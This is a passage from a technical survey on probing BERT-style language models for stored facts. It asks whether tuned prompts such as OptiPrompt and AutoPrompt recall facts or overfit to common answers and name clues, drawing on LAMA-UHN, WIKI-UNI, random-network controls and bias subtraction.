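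LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a harder subset of LAMA, made by applying two filters. The first deletes every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as with Apple and "Apple Watch". This removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second gives BERT a sentence for each part of a person's name, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [blank]", and deletes the fact if the right answer is among BERT's top three for any part. For other relations, the sentence has "city" or "country" in place of "language".

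With hand-written prompts, BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. (These figures include a second collection of facts, so they don't match the 31.1% above.) Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that receives a vector for the particular person or thing instead of its name, so it can't guess from the spelling. That version only fell from 29.1% to 28.2%, which makes it unlikely that BERT-base fell simply because the remaining facts are harder.

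Zhong and colleagues then ran the tuned prompts on LAMA-UHN, using only the Wikidata relations:

| Prompts | P@1 on all of LAMA | P@1 on LAMA-UHN | Gain over hand-written on LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common test answer | 22.0 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 21.8 | – |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 28.7 | 6.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 31.3 | 9.5 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 38.4 | 16.6 |

All the prompts score lower on LAMA-UHN, but OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks only from 17.5 points to 16.6. The name clues that the filters remove therefore explain little of its gain. Answer frequency could still explain it, because the filters leave the answer distributions as lopsided as before. Guessing the most common answer does slightly better on LAMA-UHN than on the full benchmark, and it beats the hand-written prompts.

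LAMA-UHN also keeps some questions that can be guessed from names and removes some that BERT may answer from stored facts. It keeps "Ghana Football Association" because FIFA is not part of the name and the second filter only covers people. It removes Jean Marais even if BERT had learned from his biography that he spoke French.

### Tuning prompts on a network that holds no facts

The baselines show that the tuning facts contain useful clues, but not that a prompt can use them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by tuning prompts on two damaged versions of BERT.

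The random-model control has the same layers and size as BERT, but all its weights are random, so it has learned nothing from text. The random-embedding control keeps BERT's trained layers and randomises only the vectors that represent tokens. BERT uses the same vectors to score candidate words for the blank, so the output scores are scrambled too. Each token still has the same vector every time it occurs, so a prompt can connect "Chevrolet" in the tuning facts with "Chevrolet" in the test, but the vector no longer carries anything BERT learned about the word. Zhong and colleagues added this control because they expected prompts to be hard to optimise on an entirely random network, which could hide some of what a prompt can learn.

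A random network can give right answers because it still turns its input into probabilities for the blank, and changing the input changes those probabilities. OptiPrompt can adjust its vectors until the network produces "French" for nearly every name. The scores below are averages of the published results for the 41 relations. Fine-tuning here means training all of the damaged network's weights on the tuning facts.

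| Method | P@1 with random embeddings | P@1 with all weights random |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.8 | 21.0 |

On the fully random network, OptiPrompt got 15.9 of its 16.6 points by predicting the most common answer. With random embeddings, it got 16.0 of its 20.3 points that way, so the prompts also picked up some links between names and answers. Fine-tuning found more of these links, and with random embeddings it did about as well as Naive Bayes.

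Zhong and colleagues also compared several language models on a slightly smaller test set, where every answer is a single token for all the models. On this set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% on trained BERT-base and 19.9% on the random version, while the hand-written prompts scored 30.6% on trained BERT-base. The difference between the two OptiPrompt scores is 30.9 points, almost the same as the hand-written score, which might seem to mean that tuning retrieved no extra facts.

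Subtracting the random-network score doesn't isolate recall, because some of the facts a prompt recalls could also be guessed correctly. Suppose French is the answer to 60% of a relation's facts. A prompt that recalls 70% of the facts for each answer and produces "French" for the rest will score 88%. On a random network it can only produce "French", so it scores 60%. Subtracting gives 28 points, although the prompt recalls 70% of the facts. A hand-written prompt's score also includes correct guesses, so it isn't a clean measure of recall either.

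The subtraction can also err in the other direction. If training makes the clues in the tuning facts easier for a network to exploit, the random network scores too low, and the extra guesses look like recall. The clearest case is AutoPrompt, which scored 0% on the random network. On trained BERT, its prompts produced the most common tuning answer for more than 95% of the test subjects in six relations. The prompt for musical instruments, "[subject] playingdrum concertoative electric [blank]", nearly always produced "piano". The prompt for positions held, which contains the word "consecrated", produced "bishop" every time. Shin and colleagues' ban on proper nouns and gold objects did not exclude these prompts.

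AutoPrompt's score of zero therefore reflects how badly its word search works on a random network, and is not evidence that its prompts avoid overfitting on a trained one. Even mild tuning can cause overfitting. LPAQA's prompt for positions held only adds "a" before the blank in the hand-written prompt, but this raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3% in LAMA.

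### Why a random network underestimates what a prompt can learn

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether the vectors encode something, such as parts of speech. A probe may be accurate because the vectors encode part of speech, or because it learned the task from its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and training the same probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones.

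Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

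In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a prefix of 200 virtual tokens to make GPT-2 label parts of speech. As a control task, they also trained a prefix to produce randomly assigned tags. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix reached 7.7% accuracy on the random tags, barely above the 6.6% from always giving the most common one. On the trained GPT-2, it reached 74.5%. Since the tags were meaningless in both cases, the trained network made the prefix far better at fitting arbitrary labels.

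OptiPrompt uses far fewer vectors, and its test subjects do not also appear in the tuning set, as words do in a tagging task. The 74.5% figure therefore does not apply to factual prompts. But the comparison confirms the suspicion about AutoPrompt by showing that a random network can hide most of what a prompt learns from tuning.

A better control would keep the trained network but shuffle the objects among a relation's subjects in both the tuning and the test facts. This would break the link between subjects and answers while preserving the answer frequencies. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best strategy for a control task is to repeat a word's tag from training and to guess the most common tag for any new word. Every test subject in LAMA is new, so the best strategy here would be to guess the most common answer. The control would then measure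 how much a prompt can score from answer frequencies with all of BERT's trained weights available.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a shuffle of this kind on newer models. Its probes classify a model's internal states, taken from different positions in its reasoning, as successes or failures. The control shuffles the success and failure labels among the states at each position, so every position keeps its success rate. All 50 probes reported in the main text beat their shuffled controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B.

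A shuffle would destroy the Chevrolet clue along with the stored facts, so factual prompts would still need the Naive Bayes baseline. To detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the same two controls, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of test items.

### How much a prompt can hold

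At 16 bits each, OptiPrompt's 3,840 numbers take up 61,440 bits, enough to store every answer in its tuning set. The practical limit is how much of this a frozen network can use. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single input vectors to make frozen language models reproduce a given text. Pythia-160M, a generative model not much larger than BERT-base, could reproduce up to 65 tokens of randomly chosen words from one vector. By their measure, the vector supplied about 500 bits.

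Picking one answer from LAMA's 21,000 candidates takes about 14 bits, so a single vector can easily hold a relation's most common answers. Storing all 800 tuning facts would be much harder. At five bits per answer, they would need 4,000 bits, but five such vectors would hold about 2,500. The prompt would also have to produce the right answer for each subject, which is harder than reproducing one fixed text.

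Two theoretical results address that harder task. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that for a one-layer transformer there are sets of $n$ examples that take at least $n$ prompt tokens to memorise. Both suggest that a short prompt does best by learning rules that cover many facts at once, and "always answer French" is one of the simplest such rules.

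Such rules also work on new facts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for prompts made of real tokens, success on the tuning examples carries over to new examples from the same source if there are enough tuning examples for the prompt's length. The guarantee is weak at AutoPrompt's scale of five tokens, 800 examples and BERT's vocabulary, where their formula allows a gap of about 76 points between results on tuning and new examples at 95% confidence. But it holds for any such prompt, including one that always produces "piano", so good generalisation is not evidence of recall.

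Larger models can recover more information from a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 792 tokens of random words from one vector, 12 times as many as Pythia-160M. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut trained models down to their first few layers and found that this capacity rose with the number of layers kept and with the model's width. A larger model might therefore score higher with tuned prompts partly because training can store more information in the prompts.

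Scores on random models matter when comparing trained ones. OptiPrompt scored 52.7% on BERT-large and 50.8% on BERT-base, but 19.3% and 19.9% on random versions of the two. Zhong and colleagues inferred that BERT-large may really store 1 or 2% more of LAMA's facts. The random versions can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't show how well a prompt learns on a trained model. But hand-written prompts, which were not tuned, scored 32.2% on BERT-large and 30.6% on BERT-base. That difference is nearly the same, which makes the inference more believable.

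### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also used their controls to split LAMA into an easy and a hard subset. A fact is easy if at least one of three models fitted to the tuning facts gets it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings, or a BERT fine-tuned from entirely random weights. All other facts are hard.

| Prompts | P@1 on 10,546 easy facts | P@1 on 23,493 hard facts |
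|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt scores 34.1 points higher than the hand-written prompts on the easy facts and 8.7 points higher on the hard ones. AutoPrompt's gains are 26.7 and 2.4 points. Multiplying these gains by the sizes of the subsets suggests that easy facts make up roughly 64% of OptiPrompt's extra correct answers and 83% of AutoPrompt's. The estimate is rough because the scores weight every relation equally, however many easy or hard facts it has. Adding up the published results relation by relation gives 68% for OptiPrompt and 81% for AutoPrompt. If the gains were spread evenly over LAMA, easy facts would make up 31% of them.

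So most of the gain is on facts that could be answered from the tuning facts alone. This doesn't mean that 68% of OptiPrompt's gain is overfitting. Whether a fact is easy depends on its answer and the subject's name, and BERT may have stored it anyway. If French is the most common native language in the tuning set, the native language of every native French speaker is an easy fact, even for people whose biographies BERT was trained on. The hand-written prompts got 41.5% of the easy facts right with no tuning. When a tuned prompt gets another one right, we can't tell from the score whether the model recalled it or guessed.

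Similarly, a fact counts as "hard" only because three particular models got it wrong. One of the hard facts is that Apple owns the Apple Store Online. A trained BERT can get this right by copying a word from the question, and all four kinds of prompt got it right. BERT can also guess from names, using what it learned about them from its training text as well as from the tuning facts. Some of the gain on hard facts comes from repaired grammar. About two-fifths of AutoPrompt's net gain on hard facts comes from citizenship facts alone, where the hand-written prompt scored zero.

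The hard subset is still useful, because a prompt that only gives the most common answer gets almost nothing right there. AutoPrompt's prompt for a player's position scores 100% on the easy facts and 0% on the hard ones. A prompt that favours common answers can also miss facts that another wording gets right. LPAQA's prompt produced Europe as the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, but AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's prompts produced Antarctica. On hard facts, AutoPrompt did worse than the hand-written prompts in 17 of the 41 relations, and OptiPrompt in nine.

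OptiPrompt's 8.7 points on the hard facts are thus what remains after such losses, and they are the best sign in these experiments that tuning also improves recall. Some individual answers also suggest this. When asked where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, the model answered London with LPAQA's prompt, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's, and Oslo, which is correct, with OptiPrompt's. It could have guessed Copenhagen, and perhaps Oslo too, from the Scandinavian name, so one example doesn't prove much. Zhong and colleagues accept that their method can't identify how the model arrived at any particular answer.

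### Taking the correct answers out of training

The random-weight controls remove the model's knowledge but leave the correct answers in the tuning data. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model's knowledge and trained it without any signal of which answers were correct. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewards normally go to correct answers, but here a coin flip decided each reward, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn one.

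Their main theorem states that these rewards carry no information about correctness:

$$I(R_t;\,C_t\mid H_t, X_t)=0$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ is whether the answer was correct, $H_t$ is the training so far and $X_t$ is the question. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Replacing the answer key with a different one would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged, so if the model improves, it can't have learned the answers from its rewards.

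Random rewards sometimes do improve accuracy on made-up problems. Mao and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, on made-up arithmetic problems. Early in training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of the main training stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into the next stage, which used more specialised data, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable, and only three of the 12 checkpoints from this stage gained more than 10 points on average.

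Coin flips are attractive for factual probes because they can't reveal that Antarctica is the usual continent. The theorem does not depend on which numbers training adjusts, so it would also cover prompt tuning. But these experiments did not test stored facts. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem from the question, but it needs a stored fact to give a person's birthplace from their name. Mao and colleagues also ran a task with invented people and cities, but each question came with the facts needed to answer it, so the model only had to read them.

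A gain on real facts might not come from recall. Training could strengthen the model's existing preference for French, which would raise its score on a test where the answer is often French. A run could also drift by chance towards always answering "Antarctica", and picking the best run by its test score would use the correct answers to make the choice. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits of information about the correct answers, but note that even one bit can separate a perfect run from a poor one. Averaging over all the runs avoids this problem. A failure to improve would be weak evidence that the facts are missing, because at the end of OLMo-2's main training stage, random rewards achieved little on problems that the model soon mastered with correct rewards.

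## Retesting on balanced answers and with prompt bias removed

Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a test set in which every answer is equally common, so a prompt can't score higher by favoring common answers. Xu and colleagues used it to compare hand-written and tuned prompts, and they also subtracted each prompt's bias from the model's output. Both checks remove most of the gain from tuning, but part of OptiPrompt's lead remains.

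### How WIKI-UNI equalises the answers

Cao and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations, using only facts whose object is a single token in the model's vocabulary. Within each relation, they found the median number of facts per answer, deleted the answers with fewer facts than that, and randomly cut the others down to the median. Suppose a sample of native languages had 900 facts for French, 400 for English, 60 for German, 30 for Italian and 5 for Welsh. The median is 60, so the balanced sample would have 60 facts each for French, English and German, and none for Italian or Welsh.

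The finished set has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA. The most common answer covers 1.68% of a relation's facts on average, compared with 22.04% in LAMA. The relations still differ greatly in size, with seven of the 41 containing more than half of the facts (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024, *BEAR*). The scores below are averaged within each relation first, so these seven do not dominate.

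With hand-written prompts, BERT-large's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, but the mix of answers it gave barely changed. On average, its five most frequent predictions for a relation made up 52.18% of its answers on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common gold answers made up only 7.78% of the correct ones. The five predicted words could therefore be correct for at most 7.78% of the facts, so at least 44.4% of the model's answers were one of those words used incorrectly. RoBERTa-large behaved similarly. Its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%, and its top five predictions made up 63.58% of its answers.

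Cao and colleagues saw this as further evidence of overfitting, but the repetition has two possible causes. A strong bias could override facts the model has stored, or the model could give a common answer because it has stored nothing about the subject.

### Obscure facts may explain part of the fall

WIKI-UNI may contain harder facts than LAMA, which would lower the score even of a model that never guessed. Petroni and colleagues took LAMA's Wikidata facts from a collection that links each one to a Wikipedia passage, so almost every fact in LAMA probably appeared in BERT's training text. WIKI-UNI doesn't require a linked passage, so it can include people and places that never appeared in that text. Wiland and colleagues note that random sampling from Wikidata over-represents rare entries. They see the same problem in LAMA, where many subjects in the continent relation are small islands near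 Antarctica.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023), Veseli, Singhania and colleagues tested BERT on almost four million random Wikidata facts for the same 41 relations, without balancing the answers. They sorted its predictions by confidence and measured what share of the facts it got right before precision dropped below 90%. For manufacturers, this share was 86% on LAMA and 3% on the random facts. For capitals it fell from 60% to 1%, but for native languages it only fell from 68% to 61%. Almost half of the random facts have answers longer than one token, which BERT can't produce in a single blank and which WIKI-UNI leaves out. This limit alone could explain the fall for manufacturers only if it affected nearly all of them, so the obscurity of the random facts probably matters too.

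A model's score also depends on the sentences it was trained on. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, trained BERT-large further on 99,000 sentences and tested it on 32 of LAMA's relations. It scored 33.08% when the sentences all came from general web pages and 42.51% when they all came from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA's facts. Some of this difference may come from more exposure to LAMA's common answers rather than to the facts themselves.

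With the hand-written prompts, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.6% on LAMA to 14.8% on WIKI-UNI in Wang and colleagues' tests. On LAMA alone, the stricter score from Jiang and colleagues, which gives every answer equal weight, was 8.3 points below the usual one for these prompts. Equal weighting may therefore account for a little over half of the fall, and harder facts for much of the rest. This estimate is rough because the two test sets have different answers. The 8.3 points also can't all be attributed to guessing common answers, since BERT may have stored fewer of the facts with uncommon answers.

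A better estimate would account for how well known each subject is. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used views of each subject's Wikipedia page to estimate this. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a generative model from 2019, had completed correctly, and judged 365 of them too obscure for the model to have memorised. Comparing WIKI-UNI and LAMA subjects with similar page views would show how much of the fall remains when the facts are equally well known.

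### Comparing two prompts on the same balanced facts

The obscurity of the facts matters much less when two prompts are tested on the same questions with balanced answers. Neither prompt can retrieve a fact BERT never learned, and a bias toward a particular answer does little to raise either prompt's score.

To see what score prompt bias alone could produce, Xu and colleagues answered every question in a relation with the candidate that had the highest prompt-only probability. The table shows the resulting scores for BERT-base, followed by the normal scores with the subjects included, all under typed scoring.

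| Prompts | Favourite answer only, LAMA | Favourite answer only, WIKI-UNI | Normal P@1, LAMA | Normal P@1, WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 5.23 | 1.05 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| LPAQA | 6.36 | 1.70 | 38.1 | 19.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52 | 1.71 | 43.9 | 20.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47 | 1.72 | 49.4 | 23.1 |

OptiPrompt's 16.47% matches BERT-large's score on WIKI-UNI only by coincidence. The answers OptiPrompt favours do almost as well on LAMA as the most common answers in the tuning data, which score 17.3%, so OptiPrompt seems to have learned a common answer for most relations during tuning.

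Xu and colleagues describe the 16.47% as the amount by which bias inflates OptiPrompt's accuracy. That figure is too high, because BERT would have recalled some of those facts anyway. Suppose that, with either kind of prompt, BERT recalls 30% of the facts for each possible answer and otherwise gives the answer the prompt is biased towards. The bias then adds 3.7 points to the hand-written prompts' score and 11.5 points to OptiPrompt's. The difference of 7.9 points would be about two-thirds of OptiPrompt's 12.3-point lead on LAMA.

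On WIKI-UNI, OptiPrompt leads the hand-written prompts by only 3.1 points. AutoPrompt's lead over them shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.6, and LPAQA falls slightly behind them. The favourite answers of OptiPrompt and the hand-written prompts score less than one point apart on this test, so they can't explain OptiPrompt's lead. Clues in names might explain it, because balancing the answers doesn't remove them.

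OptiPrompt's lead on WIKI-UNI could also understate how much better it retrieves facts. Suppose BERT has stored 40% of the facts in LAMA but only 20% of those in WIKI-UNI. A prompt that retrieves three-quarters of the stored facts instead of half would gain 10 points on LAMA and 5 on WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues also started their OptiPrompt vectors at random, although Zhong and colleagues had gotten better scores by starting from the hand-written prompt.

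Typed scoring makes a large difference here as well. Wang and colleagues, who do not describe using a list of typed candidates, compared the hand-written prompts with P-tuning, another method that optimises vectors. On WIKI-UNI with BERT-base, P-tuning scored 22.3% and the hand-written prompts 14.8%, a lead of 7.5 points. The methods differ, but some of the extra lead probably comes from getting the model to produce the right kind of word.

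Wang and colleagues also tried making the tuning facts less lopsided. For each relation, they cut the two most common answers down to the count of the third. They applied this to P-tuning and to prefix-tuning, which puts learned vectors in front of the hand-written prompt:

| Method on BERT-base | P@1 on LAMA | P@1 on WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning, all tuning facts | 47.5 | 21.8 |
| Prefix-tuning, common answers cut | 42.3 | 21.4 |
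| P-tuning, all tuning facts | 49.4 | 22.3 |
| P-tuning, common answers cut | 48.8 | 22.5 |

They blamed the lower LAMA scores on having less data. But less data should also have hurt prefix-tuning on WIKI-UNI, where it lost only 0.4 points. Most of the 5.2 points it lost on LAMA therefore probably came from guesses that depended on common answers.

### Subtracting the prompt's bias

Xu and colleagues' other approach keeps the test set and changes how the model chooses its answer. It works on the vector that BERT computes for the blank just before turning it into scores for words. For a prompt $t_r$ and subject $s$, the method has four steps:

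1. Run the full query, such as "Albanians is affiliated with the [blank] religion", and save the blank's vector, $\mathbf h_r(s)$.
2. Run the prompt-only query and save the vector for the same blank, $\mathbf h_r(\cdot)$.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first.
4. Pass the difference through the model's usual output layer and choose the highest-scoring word from the typed candidates $C_r$.

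In symbols,

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}_r(s)=\mathbf h_r(s)-\mathbf h_r(\cdot),\qquad \hat o=\arg\max_{o\in C_r}\; E(\tilde{\mathbf h}_r(s))_o$$

where $E$ is the output layer, which gives every word $o$ a score. The method needs no gold answers and no further training. For the query about Albanians, it changed BERT-base's answer from "Christian" to "Muslim". It also changed the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask from "forward" to "goaltender", which is correct.

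On BERT-base, subtraction lowered the hand-written prompts' LAMA score from 37.1% to 32.4% and OptiPrompt's from 49.7% to 34.1%. On WIKI-UNI, it raised the hand-written prompts' score from 20.0% to 24.2% and OptiPrompt's from 23.1% to 25.7%. The next table shows OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts, in percentage points, before and after subtraction.

| Model | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
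|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| BERT-large | 13.7 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

(The lead of 12.6 differs from the earlier 12.3 because the paper gives OptiPrompt's LAMA score as 49.4% in one place and 49.7% in another.)

The results for BERT-base fit the overfitting explanation best, since OptiPrompt loses almost all of its lead on LAMA. On BERT-large, it keeps nearly half. The remaining 6.4 points could reflect better recall, in which case the lead on WIKI-UNI would be smaller because BERT has stored fewer of that dataset's facts. They could also come from clues in the subjects' names, because subtraction only removes what the model predicts without a subject. However, OptiPrompt also keeps a lead of 5.3 points on LAMA-UHN, which excludes many of the facts that can be guessed from names.

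Subtraction also misses any bias that appears only when a subject is present. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests such bias exists. They changed the tuning loss to reward an even prompt-only distribution and to push the model away from favoured wrong answers. For P-tuning on BERT-base, the entropy of the ten most likely prompt-only answers rose from 1.75 to 2.14 (2.3 would be perfectly even). If the favoured answers had accounted for much of the LAMA score, it should have dropped, but it rose from 49.4% to 50.4%. The WIKI-UNI score rose only from 22.3% to 22.9%, so the tuned prompts' lead was still much larger on LAMA. Tuning may have evened out the answers mainly for queries without a subject, while the model kept favouring common answers when given real names. An even prompt-only distribution is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is neutral if the prompt was tuned to produce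 it.

### Whether subtraction removes too much

Subtracting the prompt bias discards information about how common each answer is (its base rate). A sensible guesser uses this information. If all you know about a person is that they come from a group in which 60% speak French, "French" is the best guess.

The output layer makes this easy to see. Its scores are log probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every word, and it only multiplies and adds. Subtracting the vectors therefore amounts to dividing the probabilities (apart from a fixed adjustment that BERT's output layer makes for each word):

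$$\hat o\approx\arg\max_{o\in C_r}\frac{P(\text{blank}=o\mid t_r(s))}{q_r(o)}$$

Here $q_r(o)$ is again the prompt-only probability. The method chooses the answer whose probability the subject raises by the largest factor, even if another answer is still more likely.

Consider an invented prompt for native language and a person with an Italian-sounding name:

| | French | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
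| Probability without the subject | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the subject | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Ratio | 0.83 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The model normally answers "French", but after subtraction it answers "Italian". Suppose its probabilities are accurate for a test in which 60% of the people speak French, 30% English and 10% Italian. For people like this one, "French" is right 50% of the time and "Italian" 35%. If the three languages were equally common, "Italian" would be right 72% of the time and "French" only 17%.

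So subtraction should lower the score on LAMA and raise it on WIKI-UNI even if the model's base rates are reasonable, and the direction of these changes is not evidence that the prompt overfitted. The difference between prompts is more informative. On BERT-base, subtraction lowered OptiPrompt's LAMA score by 15.6 points but lowered the hand-written prompts' score by only 4.7. OptiPrompt had relied much more on base rates, which are useful for guessing but are not stored facts about the subjects, and it probably learned many of them from the tuning facts.

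Subtraction can also make the method miss a fact the model has stored. Suppose the religion prompt gives "Christian" a probability of 0.90 and "Hindu" 0.001 without a subject. With a subject the model has stored as Christian, these become 0.98 and 0.002. The probability of "Christian" rises by a factor of 1.09 and that of "Hindu" by a factor of 2, so the method picks "Hindu". Since a probability can't exceed 1, no subject could raise the factor for "Christian" above 1.11.

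AutoPrompt's results on RoBERTa-large may show this kind of overcorrection. After subtraction, AutoPrompt scored 26.1% on LAMA, 4.6 points below the hand-written prompts, but on WIKI-UNI it was only 0.6 points below them. If its prompts were simply much worse at retrieving facts, the gap on WIKI-UNI would probably be wider.

Xu and colleagues defended the method by examining the LAMA answers that subtraction turned from right to wrong. For AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of these were answers that the prompt favoured, meaning that their prompt-only probability was above the average for the candidates. They concluded that subtraction had mostly removed the benefit of overfitting. But subtraction lowers the scores of favoured answers, so it would produce the same pattern even if the model had recalled those facts.

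The base-rate objection has much less force on WIKI-UNI, where no answer is more common than another. After subtraction, OptiPrompt leads there by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the three models. A fairer comparison on LAMA would give both prompts the same base rates after removing their own:

$$\hat o=\arg\max_{o\in C_r}\frac{P(\text{blank}=o\mid t_r(s))}{q_r(o)}\;\pi_r^{\text{tune}}(o)$$

where $\pi_r^{\text{tune}}(o)$ is the share of the tuning facts with answer $o$. Hand-written prompts would then have the same information about common answers as OptiPrompt. Any remaining lead would have to come mainly from how the model uses the subject.

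### Filtering out the favoured answers

Xu and colleagues ran another experiment to show that subtraction improves retrieval on LAMA despite the lower scores. For each prompt, they found the $k$ answers with the highest prompt-only probabilities, for values of $k$ up to 32, and deleted every test fact with one of those answers. Deleting only the facts with the top answer removed 17% of LAMA for OptiPrompt but 4% for the hand-written prompts, because OptiPrompt's top answers are much more common in the dataset.

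As $k$ increased, subtraction went from lowering scores on LAMA to raising them. For LPAQA on BERT-base, it lowered the score by 7.1 points on the full test but raised it by 10.8 points at $k=32$. On WIKI-UNI, the gain for the hand-written prompts grew from about 4 points to 8.1. Their normal score fell from 20.0% to 14.5%, while their score after subtraction stayed fairly stable. Without subtraction, the prompts had thus done better on the answers they favoured, even in a balanced test.

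The filter almost guarantees a change in this direction. It deletes every fact for which a favourite is correct, so choosing a favourite is always wrong on the remaining facts, and a method that discourages favourites is unlikely to reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that subtraction improves retrieval on LAMA as a whole.

The 10.8-point gain still shows that the model had information linking many subjects to their correct answers, and that the prompt's bias had hidden it. If the subject had no effect on the model's prediction, the two vectors would be identical, and subtraction would leave nothing to distinguish one subject from another. The information could be stored facts or associations with names, and the filter does not separate them.

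The filtered scores also don't show which prompt retrieves more, because each prompt favours different answers. Filtering at $k=32$ leaves 47% of LAMA for the hand-written prompts and 35% for OptiPrompt, and the remaining facts differ. Removing the answers favoured by either prompt from one shared test set would make their scores comparable.

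## Checking that the prompt still expresses the relation

Score comparisons do not show whether OptiPrompt's remaining lead on balanced answers comes from recall or from clues in names, but the prompt's meaning can provide further evidence. If a prompt about where people were born scores best on a question about where they worked, the extra right answers are probably not recalled workplaces. Cao and colleagues used cases like this to argue that higher-scoring prompts overfit the test and do not have "a stronger semantic association to the relation".

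They did not define or measure "semantic association". A workable definition is that a prompt has a semantic association with a relation if the completed sentence states that relation. "Dante was born in Florence" states the fact triple, but "Dante returned to Florence" could be true even if he had been born in Rome. Reading the prompt is the easiest test, but it helps little with AutoPrompt's strings and not at all with OptiPrompt's vectors. Researchers can also paraphrase the prompt, move it to another model, or change the subject, and check whether the answers are what they would expect from a prompt that expresses the relation.

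### A birthplace prompt for workplaces

In the work-location example from the KL comparison, "[subject] was born in [blank]" scored 40.25% with BERT-large, while "[subject] used to work in [blank]" scored 11.01%. The birthplace prompt also had a much lower divergence. Cao and colleagues treated this as overfitting because the higher-scoring prompt is about a different relation.

Most of the gap arises because "used to work in" often fails to produce a city. The sentence can also end with a workplace, an industry or a country. When Cao and colleagues added ten completed examples before the hand-written prompt, its precision on this relation rose by 26.10 points, to about 37.1%. The share of answers that were cities rose by 70.55 points, so without examples the prompt produced a city at most about 29% of the time. With examples showing that the answer should be a city, the sentence about work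 came within about three points of the sentence about birth. The 11.01% may also depend on the set-up, because the same sentence scored 29.8% on BERT-base in Zhong and colleagues' test.

One reason a birthplace prompt gets two workplaces in five right is that many people work in the town where they were born, so a model that recalls the birthplace will often name the workplace too. Although this correlation is real, relying on it counts as overfitting to the probe by the definition used here, because the model has not retrieved the fact that the test asks for. The model might also name a city that its training text often mentions alongside the person, or a common one such as London.

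Recalled birthplaces probably can't account for all of the 40.25%. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, BERT prompted with "was born in" gave the correct birthplace for only 21.1% of the people in LAMA's birthplace relation. If BERT recalls birthplaces equally often for the people in the work-location relation, recalled birthplaces could account for at most 21.1 percentage points, even if everyone worked where they were born.

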